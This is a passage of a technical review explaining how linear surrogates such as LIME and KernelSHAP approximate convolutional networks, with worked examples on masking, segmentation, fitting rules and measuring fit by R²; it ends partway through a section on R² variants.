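# Linear surrogates of convolutional networks: what they miss and how to state what they show

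## Convolutional networks, spatial decoders and linear surrogates

A linear surrogate of a neural network is a weighted sum of inputs, plus a constant, that someone fits to reproduce the network's output. The network may have millions of parameters arranged in dozens of layers. The surrogate has one weight for each input, and a person can look at the weights and form a view of what the network responds to. (Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, separate that sense from the one meant here, since such an emulator can be as opaque as the simulation.)

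Convolutional networks process images and other data arranged on a grid. Whether a weighted sum can stand in for one depends on how the network computes its output from the pixels.

### How a convolutional network computes

A strip of eight pixels has the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. A filter with weights −1 and 1 starts over the first two pixels. It multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds the products, which gives 0. It then repeats this one pixel to the right, and so on to the end of the strip. The seven results are (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 wherever dark changes to bright and a −1 wherever bright changes to dark.

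This operation is called a convolution. On a real image, the filter is a small square, often 3×3, with separate weights for each colour channel, and it moves down as well as across. The grid of results is a feature map. A layer usually has many filters, each producing one feature map, and training sets their weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe convolution as a linear transformation in which only a few inputs contribute to each output and the same weights are used at every location. They also write it as a matrix, which has 4 rows and 16 columns for a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image. Each row contains the same nine weights in shifted positions, with zeros elsewhere.

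Successive linear steps combine into one linear step, so a network made only of convolutions would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels for each output, and a linear surrogate could match it exactly. A nonlinear function after each convolution prevents this. It is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. After ReLU, the seven results above become (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which no longer shows the change from bright to dark.

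Pooling reduces a feature map by summarising each small window by its average or maximum. Averaging is linear, but taking the maximum is not. The stride is the number of positions the window moves between results. Max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns the original strip into (0, 1, 0, 1). Dumoulin and Visin point out that using a stride of two is equivalent to computing the result at every position and then discarding every second one, which is useful for understanding what happens when the image moves.

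Each value inside the network depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines this as all the elements of earlier layers that may affect the value. In a first 3×3 layer, the patch is 3×3 pixels. A value in a second 3×3 layer depends on nine neighbouring values of the first, which together cover 5×5 pixels, and a third layer extends this to 7×7. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) therefore used stacks of 3×3 layers in their VGG networks instead of larger single layers. With C channels in and out, three 3×3 layers need 27C² weights, while one 7×7 layer needs 49C², and the stack applies ReLU three times instead of once.

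In a comparison relevant to surrogates, they also replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer. The receptive field stayed the same, but the error on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) was 7% higher. Since both networks took in the same amount of the picture, the deeper one had a lower error because of its additional nonlinear steps, its smaller number of weights, or both. The comparison does not separate these two effects.

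Pooling widens the receptive field faster. A 3×3 convolution, a 2×2 pooling step with stride two and another 3×3 convolution reach 8×8 pixels. But the receptive field only limits which pixels can affect a unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a Gaussian, so the pixels with a real effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical field.

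### Networks that output a map

A classifier outputs one score per class. Other tasks need an output at every position, such as identifying which pixels of a microscope image belong to a cell. Networks for these tasks usually combine an encoder with a spatial decoder. The encoder alternates convolution and pooling, which lowers the resolution and widens the receptive field. The decoder turns the coarse feature maps into an output with one value, or one value per class, at each position.

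The best-known example is U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for biomedical images. Each encoder step applies two 3×3 convolutions with ReLU, then a 2×2 max pooling with stride two, and the number of channels doubles from one step to the next. Each decoder step enlarges the feature map, halves its channels with a 2×2 convolution, attaches a copy of the encoder's feature map from the matching level, and applies two more 3×3 convolutions. A final 1×1 convolution converts the 64 numbers at each position into class scores.

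A decoder can enlarge a feature map by repeating or interpolating values, or by using a transposed convolution, which multiplies a small filter by each coarse value and places the products in a finer grid, summing them where they overlap. With a stride of two and the filter (1, 1), the pooled strip (0, 1, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), which happens to match the original. But the strip (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and a uniformly bright strip both pool to (1, 1, 1, 1), so a decoder that receives only those four ones cannot distinguish between them. Dumoulin and Visin note that a transposed convolution can take a 2×2 map back to 4×4, but it is not an inverse and does not guarantee the original values.

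The attached copies in U-Net make up for this loss. They are skip connections, links that bypass at least one layer. *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) explains that they join information about image content from deep, coarse layers to local detail from shallow, fine ones, and cites an ablation in which a dense U-Net generalised better with the connections than without them. An input pixel can thus affect an output pixel through a short route that preserves position and a long one that passes through the coarse maps and mixes in a wide surrounding area. Fitting a surrogate to such a network also requires reducing the output map to a scalar target, such as the average score over an organ, because one weighted sum yields only one number.

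### When the image moves

A function is shift-equivariant if moving the input moves the output by the same amount, and shift-invariant if moving the input leaves the output unchanged. A map of cells should be equivariant because the outlines should move with the cells, while a class label should be invariant.

Convolution with a stride of one is equivariant, except at image borders, because the same filter acts everywhere. ReLU preserves equivariance because it treats each value separately, but subsampling breaks it. The strip of eight pixels comes from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019), which uses it to show this. Max pooling gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but after the input shifts by one pixel it gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which is not a shifted version of the first result. Taking the maximum at every position would preserve equivariance, so the loss comes from discarding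 every second result. Equivariance still holds for a shift of two pixels. Zhang measured the same pattern inside a VGG network, where equivariance was perfect up to the first subsampling and then held only for shifts by multiples of two, with the required multiple doubling at each further subsampling. After five pooling layers, the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels.

This is hard to reconcile with the common statement, repeated by Dumoulin and Visin, that pooling provides invariance to small translations. Pooling provides that invariance only loosely at best. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that, as a result, classifier accuracy falls when the shift does not match the pooling step and recovers when it does.

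Zhang's remedy is to blur before subsampling, which turns the two pooled strips into (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). These are closer to each other but still different. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) shows that subsampling by two is not equivariant to odd shifts, even with an ideal filter. Another approach is to choose which samples to keep based on the signal. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind, which keeps the sampling grid with the most energy. In a network without such changes, equivariance is approximate, and the size of the error has to be measured.

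### Three linear surrogates

People fit or derive linear surrogates of these networks in three ways, which differ mainly in what the weights multiply.

The plainest is a weighted sum over pixels, fitted across many images:

$$g(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the best surrogate of this kind as the one with the smallest mean squared difference from the network over a chosen distribution of inputs. His experiments use tables of data, so each $x_i$ is the value in a column instead of a pixel. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) flattens handwritten digits into lists of pixels, but its surrogates have the narrower aim of approximating a model's predictions for individual test images.

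A linear surrogate assigns a weight to each pixel position, which conflicts with shift invariance. Suppose a weighted sum of pixels were exactly shift-invariant, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. A single bright pixel on a black background would then produce the same output at every position, so all the weights would be equal and the surrogate could respond only to total brightness. A classifier that recognises a dog on both the left and the right of a picture responds to much more than total brightness.

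A second approach explains one image at a time and replaces pixels with regions. The standard method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, break the image version into four steps. The program divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies in which a random selection of superpixels is masked, that is, replaced with a flat colour such as the patch's own average. It runs the network on every copy. Then it fits a weighted sum to the results:

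$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j z_j$$

The inputs are now the entries of a mask vector $z$, where $z_j = 1$ if superpixel $j$ is intact and 0 if it is masked, and $d$ is the number of superpixels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that several explanation methods share this form. It also introduced KernelSHAP, which chooses the fitting rule so that the weights become Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reduces much of this growing family to a common template of samples near an input, a weight for each sample and a penalty on complexity.

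A weight $\phi_j$ refers to one patch of one photograph under one way of masking. It does not carry over to another photograph, where patch $j$ shows something else. This makes the problem with shifts less serious, since nobody expects the weights to hold after an object in the photograph has moved. But a general statement about the network then needs many such fits and an argument that connects them.

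The remaining approach involves no fitting. For a given image, every ReLU in the network either passes its value on or returns zero, and every max-pooling window takes its value from one position. A small enough change to the image leaves this pattern unchanged, unless some value lies exactly on a boundary. Within that range the network, up to its class scores, is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, called its local linear map. In the strip, the edge filter followed by ReLU gives "right pixel minus left pixel" where dark meets bright, and zero, with zero weight on both pixels, where bright meets dark. The filter is the same in both places, but the local weights differ because the image does. For a differentiable network these weights are the gradient, and *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists gradient methods as local first-order approximations,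 separately from LIME and its relatives. The local linear map is exact within its range, but that does not establish how far from the image the range extends.

### What people want from the weights

Linear surrogates are attractive because people can read them. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and a weighted sum over a few dozen regions is among the simplest models. LIME users normally see the image with the highest-weighted superpixels highlighted. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a network that had labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, it highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

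Their best-known test used a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME explanations for the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for part of the change, and the flaw was a single region-sized cue, which a sum over regions displays well. Still, the effect is large, and finding such flaws is the use most people have in mind for these explanations.

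Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged three limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds or thousands of significant weights. This is a particular difficulty for pixel surrogates, because a colour image of 224×224 pixels needs 150,528 weights.

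*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that judge whether images look authentic, separates fitting a surrogate from interpreting it. It reports how closely the surrogate matched the network for every image, because the surrogate's weights describe the network only as far as the match holds. Even a surrogate that matches closely can miss what makes the network more accurate than a linear regression. In one of Eshbaugh's experiments, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in a network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), an ordinary linear regression 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67.

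So a linear surrogate can be readable and approximate the network well on average, yet omit what someone wanted to know. Which properties of a convolutional network can linear weights represent, and what can we justifiably conclude about the network from the fitted weights?

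## Choosing the regions, the masking and the fitting rule

Before fitting a weighted sum over image regions, the user or their software must choose the region boundaries, what replaces a masked region, how many regions a typical mask keeps, how many masked images to run and how much each one counts in the fit. Each of these choices can change the fitted weights even if the network stays the same.

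### LIME with its default settings

Garreau and Mardaoui describe how LIME for images works with its default settings. It first divides the image into superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that places every pixel in a five-dimensional space (three dimensions for colour, two for position) and groups pixels that are close together. In their experiments this gave about 60 superpixels per image. LIME then makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, every superpixel independently has a 50% chance of being replaced by its average colour. For each copy, LIME records one number, usually the network's probability for one class.

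The fit counts a copy more heavily the more of the image it keeps. LIME chooses the constant and the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\phi_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\phi\rVert^2,\qquad \pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{k_i/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the network's output for copy $i$, $z_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of its mask vector, $k_i$ is the number of superpixels it keeps, $\nu$ is 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 1. The locality weight $\pi_i$ is 1 for the intact image, 0.5 for a copy with half its superpixels masked and 0.0003 for a copy with all of them masked. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the surrogate's weights towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui ignore it in their analysis because 1,000 copies far outnumber the superpixels.

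Ribeiro and colleagues originally greyed out masked superpixels and drew at random how many to keep, then which ones. With 60 superpixels, coin flips nearly always keep between 20 and 40, whereas the original scheme is about equally likely to keep 5, 30 or 55. They also limited the explanation to a fixed number of superpixels, which they selected with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.

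Other packages have different defaults. The manual of the R version, from tidymodels, lists 50 superpixels, a grey background and a removal probability of 0.5. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a Python wrapper, runs 5,000 samples with a kernel width of 25. If $\nu$ were 25 in the formula above, every locality weight would be practically 1. The implementation from deel-ai runs 150 samples with a Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2. Because "LIME with default settings" can refer to different procedures, anyone who reports a surrogate should name the package and list the settings.

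### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a strip of four pixels, all with the value 1. Each pixel is a region, and masking sets it to 0, so the pixel values $x_1$ to $x_4$ are also the entries of the mask vector. A convolution with the filter (1, 1), a bias of −1 and a ReLU adds two neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The result is 1 if both pixels are intact and 0 otherwise, so the strip turns into three values: $x_1x_2$, $x_2x_3$ and $x_3x_4$. A second layer of the same kind gives 1 wherever two neighbouring values are both 1, and the network adds its two results:

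$$f = x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4$$

The network counts runs of three intact regions. It outputs 2 for the intact strip, 1 for each of the two masks that remove only an end region, and 0 for the other 13 of the 16 possible masks.

Now fit a weighted sum to all 16 masks by least squares, counting each mask equally. The weight of a region is then the average output over the eight masks that keep it, minus the average over the eight that remove it. For region 1 this is 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, and for region 2 it is 4/8 − 0 = 1/2. Regions 3 and 4 mirror them:

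$$g = -0.5 + 0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.25x_4$$

Garreau and Mardaoui's theory leads to the same weights without enumeration. They prove that LIME's weights settle around fixed limits as the number of copies grows, and they give a formula for those limits. If $\nu$ is large, the limit for a region is twice the difference between the network's average output when the region is intact and its average output overall. If a network is the sum of two functions, its limit for each region is the sum of theirs. They also work out the limits for a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the shape spreads over $p$ superpixels and the replacement is black, each of those superpixels gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$ and the rest get 0. The four-region network is the sum of two such detectors with $p = 3$. Each detector gives its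 regions a weight of about 1/4, so the two middle regions, which belong to both, get about 1/2.

Garreau and Mardaoui point out that if a shape lies in one superpixel and a sliver of it extends into a second, the weight of the first drops to about half. Moving a superpixel border by a few pixels can therefore halve a weight, even though the network and the photograph are unchanged.

The proof of convergence is little help in choosing the number of copies. It shows that a limit exists, but its bound grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. For 60 superpixels, that factor alone is $60^7$, or about 3 × 10¹², which is too many copies to sample.

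The weights of 0.25 and 0.5 assume that all masks count equally. With the default $\nu$ of 0.25 and no ridge penalty, the four-region network gets 0.47, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.47, nearly twice those values. With 60 superpixels, the same locality weights hardly matter, because masking each superpixel by coin flip almost never produces a copy close to the original. Each region of a three-region detector would then get about 0.26. Default LIME mostly describes how the network responds to half-masked images rather than to images close to the original.

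### KernelSHAP and the Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee call LIME's locality weights and penalty heuristic choices. KernelSHAP keeps the squared error and the weighted sum, drops the penalty and counts a mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ regions with the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With four regions, the kernel weight is 1/4 for masks that keep one or three regions and 1/8 for masks that keep two. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on those two images. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for Shapley values that replaces the infinite weight with a large constant such as 10⁶. When there are too many masks to run, the package draws masks with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights and always includes the empty and full ones.

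The result is the set of Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the change in output when that region is restored, averaged over every possible order of restoring the regions of a fully masked image one at a time. The term $x_1x_2x_3$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of its three regions is restored, and each of the three is last equally often, so each gets 1/3. Adding the shares from both terms gives 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, with a constant of 0.

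The same network thus has different additive surrogates, depending on how the masks count:

| Fitting rule | Constant | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Surrogate's output for the intact strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 masks count equally | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| LIME's default locality weights, no penalty | −1.34 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
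| Shapley kernel | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.00 |

The network outputs 2 for the intact strip, and only the Shapley weights reproduce this value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that any other weights for such a sum violate either local accuracy or consistency. Consistency requires that a region's weight not fall if the network changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every context. But matching the intact strip exactly makes the surrogate less accurate on some masked strips. If a mask removes only region 3, the network outputs 0, the equal-weight surrogate 0.5 and the Shapley surrogate 1.33.

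In this network all the rules rank the middle regions above the end ones, partly by luck. A fifth region that added 0.3 to the output by itself would rank above region 1 with equal weights (0.3 against 0.25) but below it with Shapley values (0.3 against 0.33). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel divide nonlinear effects among features in significantly different ways.

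### Which inputs the surrogate approximates

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a general account of such disagreements. In its framework, the user picks a family of simple models, a loss and a neighbourhood (a distribution of altered inputs around the original). The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected loss over that neighbourhood. The paper shows that eight popular methods fit this description. LIME and KernelSHAP use the same loss and the same linear family, and differ only in how their neighbourhoods distribute the masks. Gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy versions of an image, approximate the network on noisy inputs instead of masked ones.

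They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its maximum error is at least as large as the smallest maximum error that any surrogate in its family can achieve over all inputs. To prove this, they find an input where the surrogate has a large error and build a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem shows that we can't say which explanation of a nonlinear network is best without specifying the inputs, although it doesn't show that anyone would care about the neighbourhood where the surrogate does badly.

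Han and colleagues explained the predictions of neural networks on 100 test points from each of two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy and one on credit. When they tested the explanations by setting features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods that rescale or remove features did best, but when they added random noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A test can therefore favour a method just because both alter the inputs in the same way.

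The models above were not convolutional networks, but Garreau and Mardaoui found a compatible result on images. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from the fully masked image to the original and multiply it by the difference between the two. They summed these values over each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's. The overlap (shared superpixels as a fraction of all those in either list) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with 12 layers and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a 159-layer classifier. Random choice would give about 0.05. The neighbourhood used for the approximation matters little if a network is close to linear, but in a deep network it largely determines which regions rank highest.

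Han and colleagues raise two objections to LIME. First, its implementations fit and evaluate the surrogate on the same masks, instead of holding some out as is standard, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few masks. Second, the surrogate takes ones and zeros as input, while the network takes pixel values. When the network is itself a weighted sum, LIME returns each weight multiplied by the input value, not the weight alone. A LIME weight therefore depends both on how sensitive the network is to a region and on what the region contains.

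### What replaces a masked region

It depends on the replacement as well. For a network that is a weighted sum of pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the LIME weight of superpixel $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{u\in j} w_u\,(x_u-r_u)$$

where $w_u$ is the network's weight for pixel $u$, $x_u$ is the pixel's value and $r_u$ is the value that replaces it. LIME's default replacement is the superpixel's average colour, and the differences from an average add up to zero. If the network weighs all pixels of the superpixel equally, $\phi_j$ is exactly 0, however large those weights are. A real classifier is not linear, but one that recognises a stop sign by its flat red surface could run into the same problem, since the average of a red patch is red. Black avoids this for bright regions and causes it for dark ones. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, a superpixel of black pixels got a weight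 of 0 although the network had large weights there.

A region can't be removed from the image altogether, because a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel. A 3×3 filter multiplies nine values at each position, and setting some of them to zero only gives it different pixel values. Any flat replacement also creates new edges where it meets the rest of the picture, and many filters in the early layers respond to edges.

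Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the damage from masking on networks that are now old. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16×16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them for ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. They compared it with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can work with any subset, so for ViT-S they could delete patches instead of blacking them out.

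When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predicted class usually had little to do with the original one. The transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

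They then ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, these regions overlapped barely more than those of random explanations. They also ran a top-k ablation test, which masks the k highest-weighted regions and checks whether the prediction changes. They tested each network with its own LIME explanations, those of a copy trained from another random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. For the transformer, the network's own explanations did best and random ones did poorly.

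The ablation result alone does not prove that the ResNet's explanations were worthless, because the ablation test also blacks out patches, and black patches change this network's predictions almost wherever they are. The comparison of masking colours is better evidence because it doesn't rely on that test. With the same network, image and regions, changing the colour changed the explanation, and there was no reason to prefer one colour over another.

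Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The ResNet's predictions then held up much better under masking, while the transformer behaved much as before. Training this way is a sensible precaution for someone building a network they plan to explain with masks, but it doesn't help explain an existing network, because the surrogate would describe the retrained one.

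A more recent approach is to fill the gap with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, begin with a photograph of a band-aid for which eight fixed replacements, including the mean colour and black, all fail to put the band-aid first. Their method runs LIME but fills masked regions with LaMa, a network trained to complete pictures. They compare it with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network called DeepFill. All three explain InceptionV3:

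| | LIME, mean colour | LIME-G, DeepFill | Lindl and colleagues, LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, best setting (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between ten runs (1 is complete) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per image | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

The distance compares a classifier's internal activations on masked and real images. The saliency score is better when an explanation's top regions fit in a small rectangle and the network still classifies the image correctly after it is cropped to that rectangle. LaMa's fillings are clearly more realistic, but they improve the saliency score by only 0.19 on average, while the middle half of the scores across the 100 test images spans more than one unit for every method. LIME-G also scores slightly better than LIME although its masked images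 are much less realistic, so images that are more realistic by this measure do not necessarily produce better explanations.

Inpainting can bring back the object it was meant to remove, because superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object outside the mask. In one example from Lindl and colleagues, LaMa reconstructed masked rose hips from such a rim. They therefore enlarge every mask by a few pixels, and 3 pixels gave the best average score. The filling also depends on which other regions the same mask removes, so the pixels that replace region 5 differ between copies of the image. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is one reason their explanations vary more between runs than LIME's.

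Masking with the mean colour is fast and always replaces a region with the same pixels, so it is a reasonable starting point for regions with some texture. Inpainting is worth the extra time if flat colours shift the network's predictions towards unrelated classes. If a replacement is bad, usually either the top regions change when the colour does, or the network still gives the class a high score when every region is masked, which means the masks are not removing what it responds to.

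### Where the regions end

Quickshift groups pixels of similar colour, which suits photographs because objects often differ in colour from their background. Colour is a poor guide to which pixels belong together on a scanned page, where nearly everything is black or white. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, replacing masked regions with black. They tried regions from quickshift and SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, as well as regular grids and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

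| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes with a 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion restores regions to a black page, most important first, and averages the network's score along the way. Deletion blacks out regions of the original page in the same order. Quickshift scores low on both insertion and deletion, which is odd because a low deletion score normally counts as a success and a low insertion score as a failure. This may be because scattered black fragments lower the network's confidence whatever they cover, as the work of Jain and colleagues suggests. Confidence would then fall at once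 during deletion and recover only at the very end of insertion.

The number of regions explains part of the differences in agreement, since agreement fell as the number rose. Text boxes combined with fine grids did worse than SLIC, and a plain 4×4 grid, which does not follow the text, gave the most repeatable rankings. These results support using few regions as much as they support using meaningful ones.

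The stronger argument for text boxes is based on a known flaw in the data. Many of the documents contain identification codes that reveal their category, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that classifiers rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. In a sample of 60 documents, the text-box explanations ranked the code first in 15. SLIC placed the code among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The comparison somewhat favors text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents by the text-box result. Still, SLIC plausibly ranks the codes lower because a small code inside a large superpixel shares its weight with blank paper and whatever else is there.

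Regions should be about as large as the cues the network might be using. A user who doesn't know the size of those cues can try two segmentations. If a region loses most of its weight when its borders move, or a new cue appears when the regions are smaller, the first segmentation obscured part of what the network uses. However, smaller regions require more masks.

### How much to keep and how many masks to run

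Suppose each region stays intact with probability $p$ and all sampled masks count equally. The weights of the four-region network are then $p^2$, $2p^2$, $2p^2$ and $p^2$, with a constant of $-4p^3$. At the usual $p = 0.5$, these are the weights found above. At $p = 0.9$, they are 0.81, 1.62, 1.62 and 0.81. As $p$ approaches 1, they approach 1, 2, 2 and 1, the amounts by which the output drops when a single region of the intact strip is masked. At $p = 0.1$, they are only 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, because three neighbouring regions rarely stay intact together. Averaging $p^2$ over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives 1/3, so the averaged weights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are the Shapley values.

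A high keep probability makes the copies resemble the photograph, which matters for a network that handles black patches as badly as the ResNet did. But each region is then missing from few copies, only about 100 out of 1,000 at $p = 0.9$. Duplicated evidence also gets little weight. If a network needs just one of two regions, each gets a weight of $1-p$, which is 0.5 at the default and 0.1 at $p = 0.9$. If the network classifies an image confidently but the weights are near zero everywhere, the image may contain duplicated evidence.

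*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that choosing the keep probability $p$ can have the same effect as using locality weights. If each region is kept with probability $1/2$ and a copy with $m$ masked regions has the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, the fit converges to the same limit as one with $p = 1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and equal weights. For $\sigma = 1$ this gives $p = 0.73$. Changing $p$ is more efficient because the weighted method draws many copies that have very little weight in the fit.

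Tan and colleagues' warning about LIME's stability needs more care. On 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each, LIME's top 20 superpixels overlapped by only about 0.4 between runs at $\sigma = 0.25$, even with more than 2,000 copies, while their own version was stable with 200 to 400. They attribute LIME's instability to tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. With 20 superpixels, their formula gives a half-masked copy a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, but the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui give for the LIME package gives the same copy a weight of 0.5 at the same nominal width. Also, if Tan and colleagues' keep probability is taken literally, it is so close to 1 at this setting that 400 masks would almost certainly remove nothing, in which case agreement between runs means little. Their results for larger $\sigma$, where their version again needed fewer copies than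 LIME, are easier to accept. Lindl and colleagues, who ran LIME with its defaults, found good agreement between runs.

The number of copies is the easiest choice to get right, since computation is now fast. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network in 2016, and Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds on a current graphics card. With 60 superpixels, deel-ai's default of 150 samples gives two or three masks per weight, which is very few. Telnoff and colleagues tried 100 to 8,000 masks and found that coarse segmentations needed far fewer to stabilize than fine ones.

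The simplest test for sampling noise is to repeat the run with a new random seed. If the top regions change, the fit needs more masks or fewer regions. If they stay the same, that shows only that the sampling noise is small. A surrogate fitted to 100,000 copies of a photograph with different regions blacked out would be extremely stable, but its weights could still mostly reflect how the network responds to black patches.

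## Measuring how well the surrogate fits

A surrogate can give the same weights on every run and still match the network badly, so its fit needs a separate measurement. The usual measure is R², which compares the surrogate's squared error with how much the network's output varies:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the network's output for masked image $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's, and $\bar y$ is the network's average output over the same images. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the network exactly, 0 if it does only as well as always predicting $\bar y$, and negative if it does worse.

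The four-region network counts runs of three intact regions. Its output has a variance of 0.3125 over the 16 masks. The least-squares surrogate has a mean squared error of 0.15625, half that variance, so its R² is 0.50.

That fit used every possible mask. With 60 superpixels, the masks used in the fit are a tiny sample of all possible masks, and the fitted weights partly reflect which masks were sampled. R² should therefore be calculated on held-out masks.

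### Two variants of R²

The LIME package returns a locality-weighted R², which multiplies each squared term by the copy's locality weight and replaces $\bar y$ with the weighted average. With LIME's default weights and no penalty, the surrogate of the four-region network has a locality-weighted R² of 0.69. If all 16 masks count equally, the same surrogate has an R² of 0.02.

Some papers use an uncentred R², which leaves out the average:

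$$R^2_{\text{uncentred}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

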